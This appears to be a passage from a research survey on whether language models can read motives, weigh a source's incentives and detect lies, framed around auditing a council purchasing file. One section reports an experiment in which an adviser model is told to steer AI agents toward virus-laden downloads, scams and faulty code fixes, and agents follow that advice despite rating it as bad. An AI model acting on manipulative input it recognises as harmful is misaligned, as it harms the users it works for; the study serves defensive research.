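Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. They call the ability to predict what someone will do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to act well in response to that person *functional* theory of mind. Testing people for literal theory of mind and assuming the functional kind is reasonable because people usually act on their predictions, as when someone who expects rain takes an umbrella, but the same assumption may not be reasonable for models.

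Their main example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays the same move 100 times. They measure functional performance by average regret, the reward that a player gives up per round:

average regret = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*\*ₜ is the reward from the best response in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is the reward the player got. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, so the best player has an average regret of 0 and a random player has an average regret of 1. LLaMA-2 70B correctly predicted 97% of the moves of an opponent that kept playing rock, but its average regret was 0.97, almost no better than a random player's.

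The model's even mix of the three moves is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but Riemer and colleagues argue that this opponent did not stay unknown for long. They also found gaps in cooperative games. Even when they told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, the opponent's next move, it did worse than a simple program that learned by trial and error. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

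The gap between predicting an opponent's moves and playing well against it depends on the model. Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Against an opponent that repeated one move, its average regret was only 0.07, although it predicted 64% of the moves. The researchers take this as further evidence that neither ability implies the other.

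Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared models with people more directly. In their test, a model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects, without talking to anyone. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, the model could let Liam see Ava there, send Liam out, and then move Ava. Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people who had passed two simple practice tasks attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the human participants.

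For each task, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story with questions about the same beliefs. The success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief were:

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of these models show the gap that Riemer and colleagues described, but GPT-5 doesn't. GPT-5's answers still predicted its actions poorly. It failed the questions for 102 tasks but completed 74 of those tasks when it had to act. Its success also varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than people's did.

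Slater and colleagues point out that their test covers only beliefs. The characters have no desires or intentions and go wherever the model sends them, so a high score shows that a model can plan a deception but doesn't show that it can notice one.

Another test requires each player to track what its partner doesn't know. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) bases it on *Schelling points*, the choices that people converge on when they can't communicate. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and both must pick the same word. For a baker and a chemist, the words might be "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". If both know both professions, "mixture" is the natural choice. If the baker knows the chemist's profession but the chemist doesn't know the baker's, the baker should pick "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think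 of bread. If neither knows the other's profession, only "house" makes sense.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other 13 models did so in only 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless prompted to consider its partner's knowledge. A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be exaggerated because it generated the word lists and most of its competitors were much smaller models.

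The mistake would matter in the purchasing case if the file contained a company register naming the cousin but no evidence that the officer had seen it. A model that confuses its own knowledge with the officer's would treat an accidental conflict of interest as a knowing one.

### Whether the criticism matters for reading records

Riemer and colleagues concede that prediction may be enough when people want only an insight from the model and will make the decision themselves, though such users would often still like a recommendation. The concession applies to an auditor who wants a second opinion on a file, but not to an AI agent that has to decide whether to pay an invoice, because a correct opinion about the sender is of little use if the agent pays anyway.

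There is also direct evidence that better scores on stories don't make a model more useful. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied up to four methods for improving theory of mind to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods changed the prompt and two trained the model further. The methods raised scores on existing benchmarks, but in simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, coding and editing, none produced a statistically significant improvement, and one made Llama significantly worse at physics.

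The methods helped more in counselling conversations, where GPT-4o improved significantly. The gains were still small, at most 0.21 points on overall ratings of about 7.5, and the 100 participants in one study often could not notice them. Neither model was recent by 2026, and the tasks were tutoring and counselling rather than reading case files. Still, a developer who advertises a model's theory-of-mind score as evidence that it will judge correspondence well is assuming a connection that did not appear in several easier settings.

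Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, that the tests mostly measure how well a model keeps track of what happens in a story. In their system, a model translates the story into a list of formal actions, a conventional program works out where everything is and who has seen it, and the model uses the result to answer the question. With this help, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88% on a test about people's actions at home, where human participants score 83%. On that test's questions about a person's goal, it rose from 44% to 86%. On another test, involving several people, it rose from 42% to 89%, compared with 94% for humans.

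This objection weakens claims about machine minds more than it weakens the case for using models on records. Working out who received which email, and when, is a large part of an investigator's job, and these results suggest that a program could do some of it. The remaining errors are more worrying. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of them and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning rather than to losing track of facts. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. The model had every relevant fact but concluded that she was looking for chips, even though someone who wanted them would have taken them.

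### From stories to case files

The purchasing officer's case would make an easy test story. An officer knows that a firm belongs to a cousin and doesn't want the council to find out. The officer emails a colleague, asking them to keep the paperwork simple. The test question is why the officer sent the email. The best models of 2026 would almost certainly answer correctly, because the story includes what the officer wanted, which is missing from the real file.

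Test stories rarely state the motive outright, but their writers do plant clues to it. When Chen and colleagues reviewed their machine-generated stories, they found that some revealed too much of the answer. A case file, by contrast, contains much that doesn't matter and may lack the one fact that would establish the motive.

The test questions also help by pointing to the relevant facts. A model asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new can infer that her knowledge of this matters. An auditor with a year of purchasing emails gets no such hint and first has to notice that an award needs explaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty when its prompt didn't mention the partner's knowledge, which suggests that even a strong model can miss a consideration that it handles well when someone points it out. Leading questions can also mislead a model. LLaMA2-70B found an offensive remark in every story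 when asked whether there was one, and a user who asks a model what the officer is hiding may get an answer even if the officer is hiding nothing. Newer models may be less prone to this error, but a test that contains only real faux pas can't measure that.

The largest difference between these stories and a case file is that the characters rarely try to fool the reader, since Sally is only mistaken and Lisa is only tactless. Some of the stories that Strachan and colleagues used do involve misdirection, and GPT-4 did well on them, but a reader can normally trust the narrator about what happened. A case file has no narrator, and much of it may come from the person under suspicion, who had reasons to describe events in a certain way. The officer who wrote "keep this simple", for example, may have chosen those words knowing that an auditor could read them. Games with hidden roles and advice from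 interested parties come closer, because someone gains by misleading others.

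## Tests of whether models weigh a source's incentives

*Motivational vigilance* means adjusting trust in a statement to what its source stands to gain. Suppose the council's file also contains a letter praising the cousin's firm. A vigilant reader trusts the letter less if it comes from the firm's co-owner than if it comes from a former customer. This is easier than working out the officer's motive, because the reader only has to decide how much to believe the letter, not whether its writer is lying. It also differs from judging the source's competence, since the co-owner probably knows better than anyone how good the cleaners are.

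### How much to discount an interested source

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models have this ability. They needed a standard for how much a source's incentives should matter, and took one from research on people by Kerem Oktar, one of the paper's authors, and others. In that account, a speaker deciding what to say weighs two rewards:

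joint reward = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

Here R_L is what the listener gains by following the advice, R_S is what the speaker gains if the listener follows it, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. As in inverse planning, the speaker usually says whatever brings the higher joint reward, and the listener infers from the advice what the option is probably worth.

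Take a credit card that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to the listener, and a referral bonus worth 4 to whoever recommends it (all invented numbers). If staying silent is worth 0 and β is 1, the probability of a recommendation is 1/(1 + exp(−joint reward)). For a stranger with λ = 0.2 who can earn the bonus, the joint reward is 3.6 if the card is good and 2.8 if it is bad. The stranger would recommend a good card 97% of the time and a bad one 94% of the time, so the recommendation reveals almost nothing. The probability that the card is good, given a recommendation, is:

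| Who recommends it | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A friend (λ = 0.8) | 83% | 75% |
| A stranger (λ = 0.2) | 60% | 51% |

The paid stranger's advice leaves the listener roughly where they started, at 50%, so it is not evidence that the card is bad. A reader who concludes from the bonus that the card must be bad is being cynical, not just vigilant.

### Referral bonuses and sponsored adverts

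Wu and colleagues first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. Two copies of a model, Player 1 and Player 2, looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue. Their pictures had the same answers, but Player 2's were harder. After guessing, Player 2 saw either advice from Player 1, which might be dishonest, or the answer that Player 1 had given privately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their guesses further toward the private answer than toward the advice. They also moved further when the players shared their winnings than when they competed. People had shown the same pattern in an earlier study, though they moved only slightly further toward a private answer (37% of the way) than toward advice (34%).

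Investigators rely on a similar distinction when they trust an internal message more than a press release. When the models in the experiment reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's answer in three of four conditions. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive trust, but it isn't clearly a mistake, because Player 1 had the easier picture and the models' own first guesses were mostly wrong.

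The second experiment used recommendations like the one in the table above. Someone urges the listener to get a credit card. The person is a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger, and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, a model rated the quality of the card. In separate conversations, it rated how much each person cared about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to that person. The researchers put these ratings into the rational account as λ and R_S, and checked how well it predicted the model's ratings of the card. They repeated this with scenarios about medicine and real estate. The average correlations were:

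| Model | With the rational account | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The four large models that ranked highest discounted advice from sources that stood to gain from it, much as people do. The three models trained to reason at length before answering (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational account was 0.793 when the model itself received the recommendation and −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received one, although the two prompts differ in little more than their pronouns.

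These correlations are less informative about errors than they look. The rational account takes each model's own ratings of trust and incentives as given, so a model that wrongly trusted strangers could still score well if it was consistent about it. The correlations also can't show whether models are generally too suspicious or too trusting, because a model's correlation would not change if it rated every recommended card 30 points too low. Each model also rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, in which only the person and the bonus changed, so the relevant details were hard to miss.

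The third experiment removed most of that help. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, had GPT-4o mask the brand names, and gave each transcript to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B. The models rated the product's quality, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much it cared about its viewers. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational account ranged from −0.011 to 0.190 and averaged about 0.06.

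The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product. All 12 correlations rose, eight significantly, and the average reached about 0.18. The largest rise, from −0.006 to 0.312, came when GPT-4o answered immediately on behalf of a user. Even that correlation leaves over 90% of the variation in its ratings unexplained.

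Wu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail distracts the models. As evidence, they report that the rational account generally fitted the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest. For GPT-4o answering immediately in the first person, the correlation was 0.386 for the shortest transcripts and −0.001 for the longest. But six of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real ratings would hardly ever produce such values, so the fitting procedure probably failed in those cases.

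The drop from 0.9 to 0.06 also has causes other than gullibility. The bonuses in the credit card scenario ranged from nothing to $1,000, whereas every YouTube channel had a sponsor and the transcripts didn't necessarily reveal how much it paid. Correlations with incentives shrink when the incentives barely vary. The transcripts also describe the products, which a sensible reader would consider but the rational account omits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have used information about the speakers' competence, which the account also omits. Nobody checked whether the products were any good, so the experiment can't show whether the models' ratings were wrong, only that they had little to do with the models' own views of the channels' motives.

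An auditor could easily add a sentence about incentives to a prompt, as Wu and colleagues did. The added sentence might also increase suspicion of innocent people, but they could not measure this effect because every speaker in their experiment had an incentive.

### Agents that recognise bad advice and follow it anyway

The models in those experiments were old by late 2026, and they only had to give ratings. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that had to act. The study, first posted in February and revised in October, covers six models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were built from real websites, scams and security flaws. The agents had to find a safe download among sites that spread viruses, pick the best deal from online listings that included a scam, or choose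 which of four code changes would repair a vulnerability.

At every step, another model, GPT-5, sent the agent a suggestion. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from that answer. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser. Unlike the credit card scenarios, this test doesn't reveal an incentive for the agent to weigh, so the agent has to judge the adviser by the advice.

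Without an adviser, the agents succeeded on about 71% of tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice cut it by about 41 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the largest fall, 75 points on the download tasks, and the smallest, 10 points on the code tasks. A model's success rate without an adviser did not significantly predict its success rate under harmful advice (correlation 0.28).

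The agents could nevertheless tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, they gave helpful advice an average of 0.54 and harmful advice an average of −0.47. The researchers conclude that the agents trusted the adviser naively and didn't use their own judgment of the advice. The rock, paper, scissors experiments showed a similar failure to act on what was known.

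Their remedy separates the two steps. One query extracts the action that the adviser wants. A second, which doesn't see the adviser's message, rates the state that this action leads to, giving a value *v*. A third, also without the message, chooses what the agent would do on its own. A short program then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

P is the probability that the adviser is benevolent, calculated by Bayes' rule with a likelihood of (1 + v)/2 for benevolence and (1 − v)/2 for malice. The researchers set α, which controls how fast the estimate changes, to 0.5. If the adviser's choice differs from the agent's own, the program follows the adviser only when λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

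The researchers compared this with a simple warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. Their average changes imply roughly these success rates:

| | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Separate estimate of the adviser | 67% | 74% |

The separate estimate protects the agent well, but mostly by making it ignore the adviser. The agent's success rates under harmful and helpful advice are both close to the 71% that agents achieve alone. This happens because λ rises slowly. If it starts at 0.5, one piece of advice with a positive value v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4, so helpful advice with the average rating of 0.54 raises it only to 0.57, below the threshold τ of about 0.7. On the first decision, the program would follow only advice that it rated above about 0.89, and the shopping and code tasks have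 only one decision.

The estimate also can't distinguish malice from incompetence. A well-meaning adviser who keeps recommending bad websites would lower λ as much as a saboteur would. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity. It doesn't matter to an agent that only has to decide whether to click, but it would matter a great deal if someone used λ as evidence against the adviser.

The study is small, with four download tasks and ten of every other kind. Its adviser is also more dangerous than most people who write to an AI agent, because it always knows the right answer and tailors every message. People in a comparable position do track an adviser's reliability. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (2014), Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues had 16 pairs of volunteers play a game in which one advised the other about a lottery. They used a similar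 Bayesian model to describe how players learned about their adviser's changing intentions.

### Games that hide a motive or a role

A series of choices can reveal more about a person's motives than one piece of advice, and those motives can predict what the person will do elsewhere. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, tested whether models learn motives such as greed and risk aversion from such choices. In their first game, the model repeatedly predicts another player's choices. *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior* uses a similar task with people. Participants predict whether players, identified by their hats, will share coins or keep them, and see after each prediction whether they were right. A participant who works out that a player is greedy can predict that player's choices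 even when the payoffs change.

The best models predicted actions almost as accurately as people did, but their accuracy did not improve over the rounds because they did not pick up the statistical patterns in a player's choices. The second game was an *inspection game*, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Unlike people, the models did not recognise a player's motive in this game or apply what they had seen of the same player earlier.

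This is what would happen if the models were predicting what a typical person would do and learning nothing about the individual. Their near-human accuracy would then be of little help to an auditor who has ten years of the purchasing officer's awards and wants to know what this particular officer tends to favour.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found better results in an inspection game, but the game measured a different ability. Models and 67 people played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that adapted to their behaviour. GPT-5 scored an average of 26.6 points, and GPT-4.1 scored 27.8 when prompted to predict the opponent's move first. Neither score differed significantly from people's. The other models scored between 14.2 and 25.1. In a version of rock, paper, scissors against opponents of varying sophistication,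 GPT-5 did better than people.

High earnings in such a game don't require a correct view of the opponent. The prediction prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. DeepSeek's earnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1, with predictions no better than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models switch more often. The opponent was a program following a fixed rule, so it had no hidden motive.

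Other games give players hidden roles, such as the one Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use in *Inferring Latent Intentions*. Five of its six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related word, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence, then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins by surviving until two players remain. The researchers compared agents that simply describe and vote, agents that first infer every player's role, and agents that also check the descriptions with a theorem prover, a program that verifies logical steps.

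In a tournament among these agents, run with four models of the GPT-4o generation, the spies won 9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1% of games respectively. Quan and colleagues describe the difference between the first and last figures as a 78% improvement. With 30 games for each model and pairing, that is 41 wins out of 240 instead of 23. If the players voted at random and never tied, the spy would be one of the last two players in a third of games. Spies won far less often than that, so the other players were evidently identifying them better than chance.

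The researchers' measure of inference, the attributional score, combines how close an agent's descriptions are to the majority's word with how similar they are to the other players' descriptions. Agents therefore score higher for blending in, and the score doesn't record whether they correctly named the spy. The game's rules also forbid lying. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduces intention to a choice between two roles tied to a pair of words, which makes it very different from bribery.

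*SocialGym* (2026) tested whether ten models could identify hidden opponents in six games. Nine of the ten had at least one game in which they did not reliably beat random choice. They may have done well in the others, but the result means that success in one hidden-role game is poor evidence of success in another.

### Finding conflicts of interest in documents

In all these tests, the experimenter decides what each source stands to gain, whereas with real documents someone has to find this out first. Outside records can show whether a source has such an interest, but not whether the interest influenced anyone.

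Most available evidence comes from medical research, where journals ask authors to declare their interests. Early software checked only whether a declaration existed. *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature* (2021) describes a program that searches papers for headings such as "Competing Interests" and phrases such as "Nothing to disclose". An author who hid a payment and wrote "Nothing to disclose" would pass this check.

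Language models can also extract who paid whom. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* tested a program called InfluenceMapper on studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. When the program identified a company or industry group as a study's funder, it was right 98% to 100% of the time. For research grants to individual authors, it was right as little as 54% of the time. This may be because a paper usually names its funder in one sentence, whereas a declaration may list a dozen grants to several authors. These percentages don't measure how many ties the program missed, and the program can't find ties that a paper doesn't disclose.

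Finding undisclosed ties requires a second record, which for American doctors is the Open Payments register. According to *Industry payments to physician journal editors*, US law requires drug and device makers to report their payments to doctors, and companies that don't comply risk large fines. Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte (2024), in *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting*, used the register to look for payments that authors of cancer drug trials had not declared. Counting declared and undisclosed payments together, they found relevant conflicts in 528 of 656 author entries, or 80.5%.

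A language model could do much of this matching, but it would have to avoid confusing people who share a name. Suppose a council compares 200 officers with the owners of 5,000 suppliers. That makes a million pairs, and if one unrelated pair in 10,000 looks like a family match, the search produces 100 false leads. Each is easy to check against a civil registry. Registers cover only some interests, though, and a payment register would not list the officer's cousin. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, a 2016 review, notes a lack of evidence about how common non-financial conflicts are and what effect they have.

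Models find it harder to judge whether something counts as a conflict of interest. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models appraised 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. One of the dozens of questions they answered was whether there was any evidence of a conflict of interest. Overall, the two GPT models' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of experts. But in one answer a model flagged university funding as a possible conflict, and in another a model relied on the appraised paper's own declaration that there was none.

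The first answer treats an ordinary fact of academic life as suspicious. The second is a failure of motivational vigilance, because it lets an author's denial settle the matter even though an author with something to hide would have a reason to deny it. The overall agreement with experts is also a modest achievement. At least two of the three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34 (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers considered alpha misleading with so few raters and used their own measure instead.

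### From a tie to its influence

None of these studies of documents measured whether a model can tell whether an interest swayed a particular person. There is good evidence that interests matter on average. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* cites several studies in which funding and authors' conflicts were associated with biased results. But an association across hundreds of papers is weak evidence about any one author, especially where conflicts are common. If 80% of authors whose judgment was unaffected took payments, learning that an author took one can multiply the odds that it influenced them by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. The size and timing of the payment might be stronger evidence.

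A model could look for slanted writing directly. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, tested three GPT models on finding *spin*, a misleading presentation of results, in reports of 250 cancer trials. Two of the researchers had independently recorded whether each trial met its main goal, which gave them a factual standard to compare the conclusions with. But finding spin in a paper by an author paid by industry doesn't show why the author wrote it that way, since researchers without industry money also want their trials to look successful.

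To test how well a model judges whether an incentive influenced what someone said, a researcher would need to know what that person would have said without it. The game with the circles comes close to providing this, because it records both Player 1's private guess and Player 1's advice, under rewards the experimenter chose. With human players, a researcher could show a model the advice and the reward scheme, ask whether the reward changed the advice, and score the answer against the private guess. The test should include some players who give honest advice despite an incentive to mislead, because otherwise a model could get full marks by assuming that everyone with something to gain acts on it.

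## Detecting lies in written statements

A lie is a statement that its author believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Suppose the purchasing officer's memo says, "I have no connection with any of the bidders." Deciding whether this is a lie is simpler than working out why the officer chose the cousin's firm, because the question has only two possible answers. Researchers have tested lie detection far more often than any other kind of motive reading, and have worked on automating it for about 25 years.

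### How often people are right

People are bad at detecting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put average human accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing when half of the statements are lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) uses the 54% figure as its baseline. Professionals who assess credibility often do no better than chance.

Most errors are lies judged to be true. *Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people were right 50–53% of the time and judged 59–64% of statements true.

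According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory*, people passively believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and this usually works because most communication is honest. Levine's co-author David Markowitz, quoted in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), adds that doubting everyone would take a lot of effort and strain relationships.

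On this account, truth bias is a mistake mainly in the laboratory. If 5% of the statements a person hears are lies, someone who believes everything is right 95% of the time. In an experiment where half of the speakers are lying, the same person is right 50% of the time. An auditor can't rely on believing everything because it catches no lies in either setting.

### What automated detectors achieve

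Computers do better on average. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on programs that classify statements as truthful or deceptive from the words alone. To build such a program, researchers collect statements already known to be truthful or deceptive, turn each into numbers, such as counts of pronouns, and train a classifier on them. Loconte and colleagues pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for data in which half of the statements are lies.

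Few real collections of records contain that many lies. If one statement in 50 were a lie, a program that correctly classified 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of honest statements would correctly flag about 15 lies in every 1,000 statements and wrongly flag about 251 honest ones. Where 90% of statements belonged to one class, the programs in the review had a predicted accuracy of 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would have reached by always giving the more common answer.

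Loconte and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with the researchers' choices:

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained further on labelled lies | Simple statistical model | +3.5 |
| Large language model, usually just prompted | Simple statistical model | −1.2 |
| Testing on a different dataset | Testing on the same dataset | −4.7 |
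| Data from online experiments | Data from offline experiments | +18.5 |
| Volunteers told to lie or be honest, with no check | Ground truth that researchers can verify | +5.7 |
| Labels inferred from something plausible, such as a verdict | Ground truth that researchers can verify | −5.2 |

The figure for large language models comes from only 12 reports, and the literature search ended in March 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The drop in accuracy on new datasets may matter more to anyone buying such a system, because a council's emails will always be a new dataset. Researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers on independent data. In some earlier studies, programs trained to recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about plans.

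Only 36 of the 289 reports (12%) used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, for example by having volunteers describe a video that the researchers could also watch. In another 38%, the researchers told volunteers to lie or be honest and trusted them to comply. In 26%, the researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the impressions of human raters, who are poor at detecting lies.

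The analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8% for labels inferred in the least reliable ways. A real detector is unlikely to be that inaccurate, since reversing its answers would make it right about 87% of the time. Loconte and colleagues warn that almost all of these labels belong to one type of online data, so the analysis can't separate the effects of the labels and the source. The other estimates in the table could have similar problems, because they compare different studies rather than conditions within one experiment.

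### Fake reviews and court verdicts

The most popular datasets in the field contain hotel reviews, and 74 of the 289 reports used them. Paid participants wrote the fake reviews, while the genuine ones came from travel websites such as TripAdvisor. A program can therefore score well by learning how paid participants' writing differs from travellers', without learning anything about lying.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured this effect with reviews of smartphones. Some participants wrote about phones they owned and either gave their real opinion or argued the opposite. Others invented reviews of phones they didn't own. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers and matched them to the others by phone and rating as far as possible. They then trained classifiers to separate truthful from fake reviews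 in four situations:

| How the truthful and fake reviews differed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and the source of the text | 84–87% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% |

Taking the truthful reviews from a different place added about 20 percentage points to the software's accuracy. A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that software detects lies very well, although more than half of its advantage over guessing comes from something other than detecting lies.

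The second most reused dataset contains 121 clips from court trials, labeled by trial outcome. Statements count as deceptive if the verdict was guilty and truthful if the defendant was acquitted or exonerated. A defendant who lied and was acquitted would therefore be labeled truthful, and a model could score well by guessing the verdict from the details of the case.

Miah and colleagues tested GPT-4o on transcripts from this dataset, on the hotel reviews, and on a third dataset in which volunteers described people they liked or disliked, either honestly or dishonestly. After seeing a few labelled examples, GPT-4o correctly classified 79.6% of the trial statements, 74.5% of the hotel reviews and 55.7% of the descriptions. The third dataset is the only one in which researchers collected truthful and deceptive statements in the same controlled situation, and GPT-4o's accuracy on it was close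 to the human average. A smaller language model, RoBERTa, reached 67.9% on the descriptions after the researchers trained it on part of that dataset. So the descriptions contain some signs of deception, but GPT-4o detected few of them after seeing only a few examples.

### Models that believe and models that accuse

The early chatbots that Markowitz and Hancock tested judged between 67% and 99% of statements true, depending on the prompt. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, later gave eight newer models 200 of the hotel reviews, half of them fake. When simply asked whether the writer was lying, GPT-4.1 judged 94.5% of the reviews truthful. Its overall accuracy of 54.5% implies that it classified 99 of the 100 genuine reviews correctly, but only 10 of the 100 fake ones.

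OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was much more balanced. It correctly judged 67% of the reviews with the same prompt and 74.5% with one that mentioned possible deception. Across the three main pairs of models, those trained to reason before answering judged 59% of reviews truthful, compared with 71% for the others. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts the tendency to believe by default. But DeepSeek's pair showed the opposite pattern in the neutral test, where the reasoning model R1 judged 92.5% of reviews truthful and the ordinary model V3 only 60%. Since these are the hotel reviews, even o3's score may partly reflect an ability to recognise the style of a travel website.

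The same model can be too trusting in one setting and too suspicious in another. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge audio and video recordings of people in 12 studies. When speakers described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them honest and was right 57.7% of the time. When students denied having cheated in a game, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. In one of the studies, according to Higley, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

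Dodge also described this pattern in aggressive children. How much harm it does depends on how many of the people being judged are guilty. Markowitz and Levine also tested the model on interviews with a realistic share of liars, in which most of the students were honest. The model's accuracy fell to 15.9%, while people judge these interviews correctly more than 70% of the time.

Giving the model different personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference, so its tendency to judge that people were lying probably came from the situation. A person who denies cheating under questioning may resemble the guilty suspects in many stories. If so, a compliance team that tells a model that a batch of emails comes from a fraud investigation could bias it toward finding deception before it reads any of them. The study used recordings and one older model, so this is a guess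 about how current models read documents.

### Verdicts that depend on the theory supplied

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether language models detect lies better when given psychological theories of deception. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judge 700 statements from five datasets, including the hotel reviews, the trials, the descriptions of friends and two sets of interviews about cheating. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories, for a total of 39,200 judgments. The first prompt included a short description of the theory, and the second added six relevant passages from the academic literature.

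Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as for people, and adding the passages didn't change it. The choice of theory made little difference to accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a great deal of difference to how often the models believed the speaker. These are the results for four of the theories:

| Theory | Statements judged true | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Average of the last two |
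|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88% | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| Leakage (liars' emotions show in their behaviour) | 56% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Details and complications (honest accounts contain more of both) | 47% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Verifiability (liars avoid details that someone could check) | 32% | 39% | 78% | 59% |

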